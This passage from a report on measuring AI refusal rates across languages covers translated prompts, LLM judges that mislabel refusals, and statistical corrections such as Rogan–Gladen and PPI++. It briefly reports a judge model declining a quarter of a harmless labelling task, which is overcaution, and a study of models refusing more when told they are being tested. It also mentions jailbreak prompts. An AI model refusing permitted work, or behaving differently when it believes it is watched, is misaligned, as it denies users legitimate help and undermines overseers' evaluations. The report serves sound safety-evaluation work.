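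Many prompts had their own language effects. Including these effects (τ) raised the chance that the statistical model would rank a safe response above an unsafe one, in data it hadn't seen, from 89% to 94%. Automatic scores of translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. Native speakers rated 945 of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali translations and found 40 that were poor or unintelligible. The average τ was 0.58 for poor translations and 0.13 for good ones. Bad translations were too rare to explain much of the overall variation, but they could ruin individual items. In Bengali, a request about hot-wiring a car became one about warming it up, and only 43% of the models' responses to it counted as safe.

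The native speakers also examined 30 good translations with extreme values of τ. They found a cultural mismatch in 12 of them, such as a reference to the FBI or US Social Security numbers. They didn't examine prompts with ordinary values of τ in the same way, so it is unclear whether 12 in 30 is unusual.

### Translated prompts or native ones

With translated prompts, the auditor asks for the same thing in both languages, so the gap can't arise because one set contained blunter requests. Translation also saves work, since one English set can serve many languages. Pairing often reduces the standard error, but it didn't in *SomaliBench Eval*. For Aya, the paired standard error of the gap is 5.0 points, against 4.3 if the two languages are treated as independent samples, because Aya tended to refuse different prompts in the two languages. Four of its five Somali refusals were of prompts it had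 answered in English, although it had answered only 17 of the 100 English prompts.

Prompts written by native speakers are better evidence than translated prompts of how a model treats local users, who have their own slang, laws and institutions. Akinode and colleagues compared faithful translations with versions adapted to African settings, and found that models refused the adapted prompts least often. A test that used only faithful translations could therefore overstate how often models refuse harmful requests from African users. But the adapted prompts contained more names and details than the originals, which may have affected the refusal rate in any language. An auditor can check this by comparing refusal rates for the original and adapted versions in English.

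A fully native set has no English counterpart, so its refusal rate reflects both the language and the choice of requests, and filtering those requests can skew it further. *TukaBench* also includes 343 new prompts by writers in Nigeria, but the researchers removed those that GPT-5.2 readily refused, so the refusal rate on the rest is low partly because of that filtering. The writers worked in English, and translators then produced the African-language versions. Zhang and colleagues know of no safety test that is both natively written and fully comparable across languages.

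An auditor could combine the two approaches by writing half of the items in each language and translating each half into the other. Let g be the true refusal gap, English minus Somali, and t the number of points by which translation lowers the refusal rate. The measured gap is then g + t for the items written in English and g − t for those written in Somali. If the measured gaps are 20 and 4 points, their average gives g = 12, and half their difference gives t = 8. This assumes that g is the same for both halves and that translation lowers the refusal rate equally in both directions. If translation into Somali lowers the rate by 10 points and translation into English by only 4, the average overstates the true gap by 3 points.

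## How often do automatic judges mislabel refusals, and does it depend on the language?

A gap in refusal rates between two languages can come from the judge as well as from the model. Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful requests in English and the same 80 in Swahili. If the judge labels 95% of the English refusals correctly but only 70% of the Swahili ones, and makes no other mistakes, the measured refusal rates will be 76% and 56%, a 20-point gap caused entirely by the judge.

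The judge's sensitivity is the share of true refusals that it labels as refusals, here 95% or 70%. Its specificity is the share of true non-refusals that it labels as non-refusals, here 100%. To estimate both, an auditor needs a calibration set, a sample of responses that people have also labelled.

### What each kind of judge tends to miss

Besides keyword rules and general language models, auditors use trained classifiers, which are models fitted to labelled examples of one task. In their joint exercise for government AI institutes, Vij and colleagues counted a response as a refusal if it declined the request outright and didn't comply at any point. It could still give reasons or suggest legal alternatives. The table compares that definition with the labels that two simpler judges would give if they worked as intended:

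| Response to a harmful request | Rule that searches the opening words | Safe/unsafe classifier | Joint exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines at once | Refusal | Safe | Refusal |
| Explains at length, then declines | Not a refusal | Safe | Refusal |
| Offers legal alternatives without declining | Not a refusal | Safe | Annotators differed |
| Declines, then helps anyway | Refusal | Unsafe | Not a refusal |

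Keyword rules take little compute and always give the same response the same label, but they miss indirect refusals. In Farsi, the tested models often explained first and declined later, or offered a legal alternative without stating a refusal. Vij and colleagues also found that refusals in French, Japanese and Korean were indirect, which they attribute to politeness.

Models don't always reply in the language of the prompt, which causes a further problem for a rule that looks for English phrases. In the joint exercise, 62% of the responses to one set of Japanese prompts were in English, and one model answered more than 75% of its Telugu prompts in English. The rule could find refusals only among the English replies, so a model that switched to English more often would appear to refuse more.

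Many safety classifiers, such as Llama Guard 4, label text as safe or unsafe. Refusals, harmless answers and nonsense can all be safe, so the share of safe responses isn't a refusal rate. A classifier trained on refusals would avoid this problem, but it would probably work best on the languages and phrasings in its training examples.

A language model judge can apply a more detailed definition of refusal, including the rule that a refusal followed by help doesn't count. It may still misapply that rule, and measuring how often requires comparing its labels with human labels.

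### The joint exercise in ten languages

The institutes tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, and used a third model as the judge. Speakers of each language then checked the judge's labels and disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9% of responses), Telugu (15.0%) and Mandarin (10.6%), followed by Farsi (8.9%), French (8.3%) and Korean (6.7%). In English, Cantonese, Malay and Swahili, they disagreed on 5% or less. A shortage of training text can't fully explain these differences, since far more text exists in Japanese than in Swahili.

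The most common cause of mislabeling was a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. The judge often rated such responses acceptable because of the warning. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model explained what the test would need and recommended getting legal advice. The judge rated this response acceptable, but the human annotator did not.

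These percentages appear to describe evaluation labels, meaning whether a response was acceptable, and not whether it was a refusal. The Japanese institute published enough detail to separate the two for 400 prompts about privacy, copyright and crime:

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals according to people | 152 | 224 |
| Refusals that the judge also labelled as refusals | 67 (44%) | 150 (67%) |
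| Non-refusals that the judge labelled as refusals | 0 of 248 | 0 of 176 |
| Refusal rate according to people | 38.0% | 56.0% |
| Refusal rate according to the judge | 16.8% | 37.5% |

Across both models, the judge and the annotators disagreed about acceptability on 7% of these responses and about refusal on 20%. The main cause of the published discrepancies was that the judge wrongly accepted harmful responses, but this did not affect the refusal rate here, because the judge correctly labelled all 59 of those responses as non-refusals. The error in the refusal rate came from refusals that the judge missed.

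The 18.9% for Japanese is well above 7%, probably because it also covers jailbreak prompts, which caused the most disagreement in every non-English language in which the institutes used them.

The French results also show more disagreement about refusal (8%) than about acceptability (3%). The headline figure for French, 8.3%, is closer to the figure for refusal, so the headline figures may not all measure acceptability.

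Elsewhere the institutes describe the refusal errors but don't count them. In Farsi, the judge missed even explicit refusals unless they came at the start of the response. In Swahili, it labelled significantly more responses as refusals than people did, although it missed one that opened with "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't"). An audit that used this judge would probably underestimate the refusal rate in Farsi and overestimate it in Swahili.

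The judge's sensitivity also depended on which model wrote the refusals. In Japanese, the 95% intervals for sensitivity were 36% to 52% for Model 1 and 61% to 73% for Model 2, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A judge validated on one model's refusals may do much worse on another's, even in the same language.

The exercise can't show how much of the variation between languages comes from the judge's language skills. The Farsi and Cantonese tests left out the jailbreak prompts, and many responses in the Japanese and Telugu tests were in English. The annotators also applied the definition of a refusal differently. The French team counted some responses as refusals when they gave a warning and then harmless general information. The Mandarin team did not count responses that called an activity illegal and suggested a legal route, unless those responses also declined outright.

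Human labels are an imperfect standard. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds on a second reading. According to the Japanese team, the annotators could see the judge's labels. The Korean reviewers sometimes reconsidered because of those labels, so the published figures may understate how often humans disagree with the judge. The Japanese team recommends hiding the labels in future.

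### What Cohen's κ measures

Two people who label most responses as non-refusals will often agree by luck. Cohen's κ (kappa) corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Here pₒ is the observed share of responses on which the two labels agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each rater kept its own refusal rate but assigned labels at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

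For Model 1 in Japanese, the judge and the annotators agreed on 315 of 400 responses, so pₒ is 0.79. By chance, both would label a response "refusal" with probability 0.38 × 0.168 and "not a refusal" with probability 0.62 × 0.832, so pₑ is 0.58. κ is (0.79 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or about 0.49 using the unrounded inputs. For Model 2, κ is 0.64.

κ treats a missed refusal and a false one alike. Two judges with the same κ could bias the refusal rate in opposite directions, so an auditor should publish the counts as well.

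### The Indic study

Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, obtained much better agreement for refusal labels in most languages. Their study asked whether models refuse more when told that they are being tested. Four models answered harmful and harmless prompts in English and five Indian languages, and Gemma 4 31B labelled the responses without being told which model had written them. One native speaker per Indian language then reviewed 320 of its labels. A second language model, GPT-6 Luna, labelled a larger sample of 1,200 responses per language:

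| Language | Agreement with native speaker | κ with native speaker | κ with second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 95.6% | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Kannada | 94.1% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Bengali | 93.4% | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Tamil | 92.8% | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Telugu | 78.8% | 0.56 | 0.88 |

The Telugu reviewer agreed with the judge about as often as the Japanese annotators did for Model 1, but the disagreements went in the opposite direction. In all 68 of them, the judge had labeled the response a refusal and the reviewer had labeled it compliant. If the reviewer was right, the judge overstated the refusal rate in that sample by 21 percentage points.

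Each sample of 320 labels covers only 16 prompts, with 20 responses to each, because four models answered every prompt under five introductions. Four of the 16 prompts account for 46 of the 68 disagreements. On the other 12, the reviewer accepted 218 of 240 labels, or 91%, close to the figure for Tamil.

The clustering also makes the Telugu result less precise than it looks. If the disagreements were spread evenly among the four prompts and evenly among the other 12, ρ would be about 0.26 and the design effect about 6. The 320 labels would then give about as much information as 54 independent ones, and the 95% interval for agreement would be 66% to 88% instead of 74% to 83%.

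A poor grasp of Telugu is only one possible explanation, and the second judge's results are evidence against it unless both judges made the same mistakes. The reviewer may instead have used a narrower definition of refusal. Garg and colleagues told the judge to count a response as a refusal if it gave no substantive help or offered a safe alternative, but a reader could reasonably consider a safe alternative an answer. With one reviewer per language, the data can't separate the reviewer's standard from the judge's error. The reviewers could also see the judge's labels, so the high values in the other four languages may be somewhat inflated.

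### Why κ is unstable when refusals are rare

A low κ doesn't always mean that the judge is bad. Suppose that a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% whatever it reads:

| True refusal rate | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92.5% | 0.85 |
| 10% | 94.5% | 0.74 |
| 2% | 94.9% | 0.40 |

The judge is equally accurate in all three rows. κ falls because two raters who label almost every response "not a refusal" would agree most of the time by chance, which leaves little room for agreement above chance. An auditor who compared κ on harmful and harmless prompts could wrongly conclude that the judge was worse at detecting over-refusal.

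When refusals are rare, κ also depends on very few responses. In a calibration set of 100 responses with two true refusals, a judge that never mislabels a non-refusal as a refusal gets a κ of 1 if it finds both refusals, 0.66 if it finds one and 0 if it finds neither. In all three cases, the judge agrees with the true labels on at least 98% of responses.

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They had GPT-4o Mini answer 300 English requests for advice or decisions in areas such as finance, then translated the answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi with Google Translate. Six language models judged all six versions. The researchers measured how consistently each judge treated the same answer with Krippendorff's α (alpha), a relative of κ that allows more than two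 sets of labels.

GPT-4o Mini refused almost none of these requests. Two of the judges, Gemma and Command A, gave matching refusal labels across languages 99.89% of the time, yet both had an α of 0.00. A single refusal label among the 1,800 judgements would produce exactly these figures. Gemini's labels matched 99.88% of the time, and its α was 0.86. It would get about that α if it had labelled one answer as a refusal in all six languages and another in only one. The difference between 0.00 and 0.86 could therefore result from the labels on one answer.

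### Judging the same response in six languages

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also had the judges label 56 responses to requests about violence, crime and similar topics. α is more informative here because refusals were common. Each judge's refusal labels were stable across the six languages, with an α between 0.86 and 0.99. Different judges agreed about as well in Telugu (0.92) as in English (0.90). They agreed less about whether a response was safe, with an α of 0.60 in English and 0.42 in Telugu.

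These results suggest that current judges can recognise a plain refusal in all six languages. The study had no human labels, so it can't show whether the judges' labels were correct. Translated refusals also keep the structure of the English originals, whereas the Farsi refusals that the judge missed in the joint exercise put the explanation first. A judge could therefore pass a test on translated responses and still miss many of the refusals that models compose in Farsi.

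An auditor could measure the judge's sensitivity separately for direct and indirect refusals in the calibration set. If sensitivity is low only for indirect refusals, better instructions for the judge may help. If it is low for both, the judge may not understand the language well enough.

### When the judge itself refuses

Judges in a safety audit have to read dangerous requests and sometimes dangerous answers, and they may decline to label them. In *JudgeSense*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined a quarter of the items in one task, even though the task was only to pick the more relevant of two passages about COVID-19. Claude Opus 4.7 declined about 5% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did.

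Another 168 of Sonnet's 1,000 replies contained no readable verdict. A program that counted both kinds of failure as formatting errors would report an error rate of 41.7%, but the rate was 22.4% among the items Sonnet attempted. Because of the missing verdicts, Sonnet could have kept the same verdict on anywhere from 49% to 75% of items when the researchers reworded the instructions.

If the judge in a refusal audit declines to label some responses, the missing labels could easily favour the model under test. Suppose a model refuses 150 of 200 harmful requests, and the judge declines to label 20 of the 50 compliant answers because they are dangerous. Dropping those 20 raises the measured refusal rate from 75% to 150/180, or 83%. If the auditor's software instead counts the judge's own "I can't help with that" as the label "refusal", the rate becomes 85%. Labelling such responses by hand avoids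 both errors, as Dahir did with the 34 that Sonnet 4.5 declined to label in *SomaliBench Eval*.

### How often do researchers check the judge?

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed 33 language-processing papers that used a language model as a judge. Of these, 23 compared the judge with people or an existing answer key in at least one language, two checked only whether the judge was consistent, and eight did not check it directly. Three of those eight used the judge on low-resource languages, such as Nepali and Yoruba.

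Even the 23 didn't always check the judge in the relevant languages. One team built a judge for conversations in English, French, German, Italian and Chinese, but compared it with human ratings only in English. Four of the 33 papers dealt with safety or toxicity, and three of those four didn't check the judge directly.

The review also cites a study by Fu and Liu of judges in 25 languages. Average consistency across languages was only about 0.3 on a version of κ for several raters, and it was lowest in languages with few resources. The tasks included translation and summarisation, which probably leave more room for disagreement than refusals do. The result is still a reason not to assume that a judge validated in English will work in other languages.

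Checking a judge on a small sample leaves its error rate quite uncertain. If it labels 35 of 50 Swahili responses correctly, its estimated error rate is 30%, with a 95% interval of about 19% to 44%.

The interval for sensitivity is wider still, because sensitivity is estimated from only the true refusals. If ten of the 50 responses are refusals and the judge finds seven, its sensitivity is also 70%, but the interval runs from about 40% to 89%. When refusals are rare, narrowing the interval by adding responses at random requires labeling many more responses.

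Comparing the judge's accuracy in two languages takes even more labels. To detect a fall from 80% in English to 70% in Swahili with 80% power, an auditor would need about 290 independent responses in each language. Sixteen prompts with 20 responses each would give 320 labels per language, but these may contain little independent information, as the Telugu sample shows.

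## How does judge error distort a comparison, and can it be corrected?

The refusals that a judge misses lower the measured refusal rate, and the non-refusals that it labels as refusals raise it. Together, these two mistakes give

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate).

The first term is the refusals that the judge finds, and the second is the non-refusals that it mistakes for refusals. Rearranging gives

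observed rate = (1 − specificity) + J × true rate,

where J is the judge quality, sensitivity plus specificity minus one. When the true rate rises by 10 points, the observed rate rises by only 10 × J points. With a useless judge, J is 0 and every model gets the same score.

Missed refusals and answers miscounted as refusals cancel out exactly when the true refusal rate is (1 − specificity)/(2 − sensitivity − specificity). Below that rate the judge overstates refusals, and above it the judge understates them. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, for which the crossover is at 75%. A judge is therefore likely to overstate refusal rates on harmless prompts, where true rates are usually low. Suppose a model refuses 1% of harmless prompts, and the judge has 90% sensitivity and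 95% specificity. The observed rate is 5.9%, and about 85% of the responses labeled as refusals are actually answers.

Two models can also get different scores from a judge that is equally accurate on both. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, jailbreaks truly succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly, but the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply that the judge catches 76% of the first system's harmful responses and 90% of the second's, and wrongly flags 16% and 30% of their harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a similar problem in a jailbreak study, where two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's characteristic safe responses for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models.

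Languages can differ in the same way. In this invented case, a model refuses 80% of harmful requests in both English and Telugu:

| | English | Telugu |
|---|---|---|
| True refusal rate | 80% | 80% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 97% | 80% |
| Judge's specificity | 95% | 90% |
| Refusals the judge finds | 77.6% | 64% |
| Non-refusals it labels as refusals | 1% | 2% |
| Observed refusal rate | 78.6% | 66% |

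The judge's errors have created a gap of 12.6 points. With 200 responses per language, an unpaired test would give a p-value of about 0.005. The model would have to refuse 98% of the Telugu requests for the two observed rates to be equal.

### Does a constant error cancel?

An auditor might reply that one judge labelled both sets of responses, so its errors cancel when one rate is subtracted from the other. This is partly right. If sensitivity and specificity are the same in both conditions, the term (1 − specificity) drops out and

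observed gap = J × true gap.

A judge with a J of 0.7 would shrink a true gap of 20 points to 14. The gap would keep its sign, so the auditor would still rank the two conditions correctly unless sampling error reversed the order.

Even a constant error rate makes real differences much harder to detect. Models A and B, from the worked example of a paired test, refused 90% and 84% of 200 harmful prompts and disagreed on 24 of them. Suppose a judge with the Telugu error rates labels both models' responses, and its mistakes on the two are independent. The expected gap falls from 6 points to 4.2. The judge also creates new disagreements, because when both models refuse a prompt, it often misses one of the refusals. The share of discordant pairs rises from 12% to 36%. The expected gap is then about one standard error, down from 2.5 with correct labels. The auditor would need about 1,600 prompts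 to detect it with 80% power, compared with 260 if every label were correct.

The sign is safe only if the error rates are equal. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, splits the observed gap into two parts. For refusal rates, with the gap taken as the second condition minus the first, the split is

observed gap = J₁ × true gap + [ΔSe × r₂ − ΔSp × (1 − r₂)].

J₁ is the judge quality in the first condition, r₂ is the true refusal rate in the second, and ΔSe and ΔSp are the changes in sensitivity and specificity from the first to the second. In the language example, the true gap is zero and the bracket is −0.17 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = −0.126, which accounts for the entire observed gap of 12.6 points. The observed gap has the wrong sign whenever the bracket is larger in magnitude than the first term and has the opposite sign. If the true gap is small, as it often is between successive versions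 of a model, a small difference in the judge's error rates is enough to cause this.

Li measured how often this happens with coding agents, using automated tests of the code as the reference. Three judges each compared 20 pairs of agent versions on 250 programming tasks. Li detected unequal judge error in 32 of the 60 comparisons. In eight comparisons, the judge's labels alone indicated an improvement that the test results didn't establish. In a separate set of customer-service tasks, one judge reversed a nine-point gap because it penalised a procedural habit that the official scoring ignored. Refusals are easier to recognise than working code, so these errors may be larger than those in a refusal audit. But refusal judges can also treat models unequally, as the Japanese results from the government institutes' joint exercise showed.

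A judge can even get the sign of the gap wrong while treating both models alike, if its accuracy varies across prompts. Only the discordant prompts contribute to the true gap, so the result depends on the judge's accuracy on those prompts. Of the 200 prompts in the example, A alone refused 18 and B alone refused six. Suppose that J is 0.2 on the first group, perhaps because refusals of those requests tend to be indirect, and 0.9 on the second. The expected measured gap is then (18 × 0.2 − 6 × 0.9)/200, or −0.9 points, although A's true refusal rate is 6 points higher than B's.

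### Inverting the formula

If the auditor knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, the formula can be solved for the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / J.

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from 1978 research on medical screening tests. In the language example, it gives (0.786 − 0.05)/0.92 = 80% for English and (0.66 − 0.10)/0.70 = 80% for Telugu, so the false gap disappears.

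*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of machine-written peer reviews, applies the correction to a language model that judged whether two reviewers had made the same criticism of a paper. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Where it had matched about 20% of the pairs, the correction moved the result by less than a percentage point, because 20% is almost exactly this judge's crossover rate. The correction made more difference where the judge had matched only 5% to 8% of the pairs. By the formula, an observed 5% becomes 2.1%. The study's conclusions stayed the same, but a correction that cut an over-refusal rate by more than half could easily change a ranking.

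The corrected rate can also be impossible. If the judge's estimated specificity is 95% and it labels 3% of responses as refusals, the formula gives a negative refusal rate. Software usually replaces this with zero, but a negative rate means that the estimated specificity is too low for these responses, or that chance contributed to the result.

### What the correction costs

Estimating sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set adds uncertainty. Lee and colleagues give the standard error of the corrected rate. With r for the corrected refusal rate, o for the observed one, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity, it is

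SE² = [o(1 − o)/n + r² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − r)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀] / J².

Here n is the number of responses that only the judge labelled, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of true refusals and true non-refusals in the calibration set.

Suppose that a Telugu speaker labels 50 responses and finds 40 refusals and 10 non-refusals. Even if the judge labels so many other responses that the first term vanishes, the standard error is

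√[(0.8² × 0.16/40 + 0.2² × 0.09/10) / 0.7²] ≈ 0.077.

The 95% interval is therefore about 80% ± 15 points. The same number of labels in English, where the judge is better, gives ± 5.5 points. The margin for the gap between the languages is ± 16 points, so the corrected result is consistent with both no gap and the false 12.6-point gap that the judge produced. The correction removes the bias on average but makes the estimate less precise.

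Lee and colleagues simulated tests with 1,000 judged responses and 200 calibration labels, using a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. The usual 95% interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except when the true rate was near the crossover. The corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

An auditor with 50 human labels could also ignore the judge and report the refusal rate among those 50. In Telugu, that would give a margin of ±11 points, compared with ±15 points from the corrected judge. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than human labels alone, assuming unlimited judged responses. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. When both are 90%, the judge helps only for true rates between 17% and 83%, and when both are 95%, only for true rates between 6%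 and 94%. Many refusal rates lie outside those ranges. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, improved on human labels alone, although one judge did on another benchmark.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to adjust for luck in which responses people happened to label. The estimate is

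human rate in the calibration set + λ × (judge's rate on the other responses − judge's rate in the calibration set).

Suppose people find refusals in 42 of 50 Telugu responses, or 84%. The judge labels 35 of the same 50 as refusals, or 70%, but only 66% of the thousands of other responses. The 50 calibration responses therefore probably have a higher refusal rate than the others. With λ = 0.5, the estimated refusal rate is 84 + 0.5 × (66 − 70) = 82%.

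The original method sets λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, uses the λ that gives the smallest standard error. When judged responses far outnumber human labels, this λ is about J × r(1 − r)/[o(1 − o)], which is 0.88 for the English judge and 0.50 for the Telugu one. As the judge gets worse, λ approaches zero and the estimate approaches the human-labelled rate in the calibration set. The Rogan–Gladen correction instead divides by J, so its errors become very large when the judge is poor.

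These are the 95% margins from 50 human labels in the language example, with unlimited judged responses:

| Method | English | Telugu |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ± 11.1 points | ± 11.1 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | ± 5.5 points | ± 15.1 points |
| PPI (λ = 1) | ± 5.1 points | ± 11.1 points |
| PPI++ | ± 4.9 points | ± 8.9 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI always has a smaller standard error than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, unless the judge is perfect, and that no standard method improves on PPI++ for yes-or-no labels. The paper also tests the methods on Chatbot Arena votes for three pairs of models, using 10% of the votes for calibration. The judges were poor, with a J between 0.14 and 0.46. The average 90% interval was 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 with Rogan–Gladen. By the usual formula,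 the 41 to 49 votes in each calibration set would alone give an interval 24 to 26 points wide, so even with PPI++ these judges apparently did not reduce the number of human labels needed.

PPI++ requires a calibration set that is a random sample of the responses under test. Rogan–Gladen requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity be the same in both sets, so the calibration set can contain a different share of refusals. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen for this reason. Suppose the true Telugu refusal rate is 80%, but the auditor calibrates on equal numbers of Telugu refusals and non-refusals. The judge labels 45% of the calibration set and 66% of the real responses as refusals. PPI with λ = 1 then gives 50 + (66 − 45) = 71%, while Rogan–Gladen gives the correct 80%. For PPI to reach 80%, λ would have to be 1/0.7. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge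 Estimation*, shows that this choice, λ = 1/J, turns PPI++ into the Rogan–Gladen correction.

### One calibration set for several models

Human labels are expensive, so an auditor may want to calibrate the judge on one model or language and apply the result to the rest. If two conditions share the same estimates of sensitivity and specificity, the corrected gap is simply

corrected gap = observed gap / J.

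This undoes the shrinkage from a constant error. But if the error rates differ, it also enlarges the false part of the gap by dividing it by J. In the language example, the true gap is zero and the raw gap is 12.6 points. Calibrating both languages on English responses increases the gap to 12.6/0.92 = 13.7 points, and calibrating both on Telugu responses increases it to 18.

The Japanese results from the joint exercise show how large the effect can be with real refusals. The two models' refusal rates were 18 points apart in the human annotations and 21 points apart in the judge's raw labels. Correcting both rates with the judge's sensitivity for the second model (67%) would give a gap of 31 points, and using its sensitivity for the first (44%) would give 47. Li found the same problem with coding agents, where reusing an old version's calibration for its successor raised the comparison's error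 from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

Fiedler simulated two models with a true difference in accuracy of 5 points and a poor judge, whose J was 0.3 for the first model. When J was also 0.3 for the second model, the raw gap was too small and the shared correction was appropriate. As J for the second model rose to 0.6, the shared correction became more biased than the raw scores, and its 95% interval contained the true difference less often. The PPI++ interval, which used separate calibration labels for each model, contained the true difference close to 95% of the time at every value of J.

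Fiedler then compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with an answer key. Two judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. The shared calibration used a third of the questions and labels for Qwen only, as if Qwen were an established model and Gemma a newcomer. In biology, Gemma was really 4.8 points more accurate:

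| Estimated lead for Gemma in biology | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge labels | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++, same number of labels as shared | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) | 13.7 (4.2 to 22.4) |

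With shared calibration, the estimate has the wrong sign and an interval far from zero. Fiedler calls this a sign reversal, but the wrong model was already ahead in the raw labels. Dividing by a positive J can't change the sign of a gap, so a shared correction can never create or repair a reversal. It does enlarge a wrong gap, and readers may trust the result more because it has been "corrected".

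PPI++ got the sign right but overstated Gemma's lead, and one of its two intervals missed the true value. Doubling the number of labels narrowed the intervals without moving them much, and both then missed the true value. These results come from a single random split into calibration and test questions, so an unlucky split may be partly responsible for the errors.

Fiedler recommends checking two diagnostics before trusting a corrected comparison. The first is J for each model, with a confidence interval, because a low J makes any correction unstable. The second is ΔJ, the difference in J between the models. In biology, both clearly indicated problems. With Mistral Large as judge, J was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, and the confidence interval for ΔJ excluded zero.

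The diagnostics can also miss a serious problem. In mathematics, the models were only 0.3 points apart, and both intervals for ΔJ included zero. Yet the shared correction put Gemma significantly behind with both judges, by 8.9 points with one and 5.7 with the other. Fiedler therefore treats a ΔJ near zero as necessary but not sufficient for sharing a correction.

ΔJ can be exactly zero even when the judge's errors differ greatly between systems. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, J is 0.6 for both systems because the second system's higher sensitivity offsets its lower specificity. A shared correction would widen the false gap from 14 points to 23. Auditors should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately. Small calibration sets can also hide a real difference in J. In the English and Telugu example, the true ΔJ is 0.22, but with 50 labels per language a typical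 95% interval would run from −0.05 to 0.49. An auditor who shared the calibration because this interval includes zero would be treating a non-significant difference as proof of equality.

### Planning a calibration set

The safest plan is to have people label a random sample of responses from every model and language in the comparison. Because of clustering, the labels should come from as many different items as possible. In the Telugu example, a margin of ±5 points would require about 160 human labels with PPI++, 250 without the judge and 460 with Rogan–Gladen, even with unlimited judged responses.

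A random sample contains few refusals if the model rarely refuses, so the auditor may want to choose the mix. For Rogan–Gladen, the formula for the standard error implies that the best ratio of refusals to non-refusals is

m₁/m₀ = [r√(Se(1 − Se))] / [(1 − r)√(Sp(1 − Sp))].

For the Telugu judge, this gives 42 refusals and eight non-refusals out of 50, so a typical random sample, with 40 and 10, is already close to ideal. An equal split would widen the margin from 15 to 18 points. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a pilot of about ten responses of each kind to estimate the judge's error rates before choosing the rest.

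Nobody knows which responses are refusals until someone has labelled them, so an auditor might instead pick equal numbers of responses that the judge called refusals and non-refusals. This gives the wrong error rates. In the Telugu example, the sample would contain too many of the refusals that the judge missed, and the judge's sensitivity would appear to be about 67% instead of 80%. The auditor can remove this error by weighting each response according to how under-represented its judge-assigned group is in the sample.

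Over-refusal tests need an especially precise estimate of the judge's specificity. If the judge makes no mistakes on 200 labelled answers, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of answers it mislabels as refusals still extends to 1.9%, which is higher than any over-refusal rate in Anthropic's published table. When refusals are this rare, it may take less work for people to check every response the judge labels as a refusal, plus a random sample of the others to find missed refusals.

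*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) proposes a compromise that needs fewer labels. The auditor calibrates the judge on one model, then labels a small sample from each of the others and tests whether the calibrated scores are right on average. If a model fails the test, the auditor recalibrates the judge for it or doesn't publish its rate. In the paper's test with nearly 5,000 prompts, the calibration carried over to three other systems but failed for a deliberately unhelpful one, whose scores it overstated by 0.31. However, the reference labels came from GPT-5, not people, and a system designed to be unhelpful is an easy case to catch. With 50 Telugu labels, this check would detect a poorly fitting English calibration only a little over half the time.

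An auditor may also need to show that a refusal rate exceeds a required minimum. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts such a requirement into a threshold for the judge's labels. If a model must refuse at least 75% of harmful requests, the Telugu judge should label at least 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.75 = 62.5% of its responses as refusals. The model in the example scores 66%, so it would pass a large enough test if the judge's error rates were known exactly. When the error rates are estimated from 50 labels, the threshold must rise to about 71% to keep the risk of wrongly passing a model at 5%, and the model fails although its true rate is 80%. Feng and colleagues call this loss of power the "oracle gap", and more calibration labels reduce it.

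If the auditor cannot get more human labels, they can rule out implausible error rates for the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's error rates together, while keeping the error rates within a range that the human labels support. This method allows some bias to reduce random variation. It reduced the average squared error by up to about 9%, and by up to about 30% when responses were also grouped by the judge's confidence.

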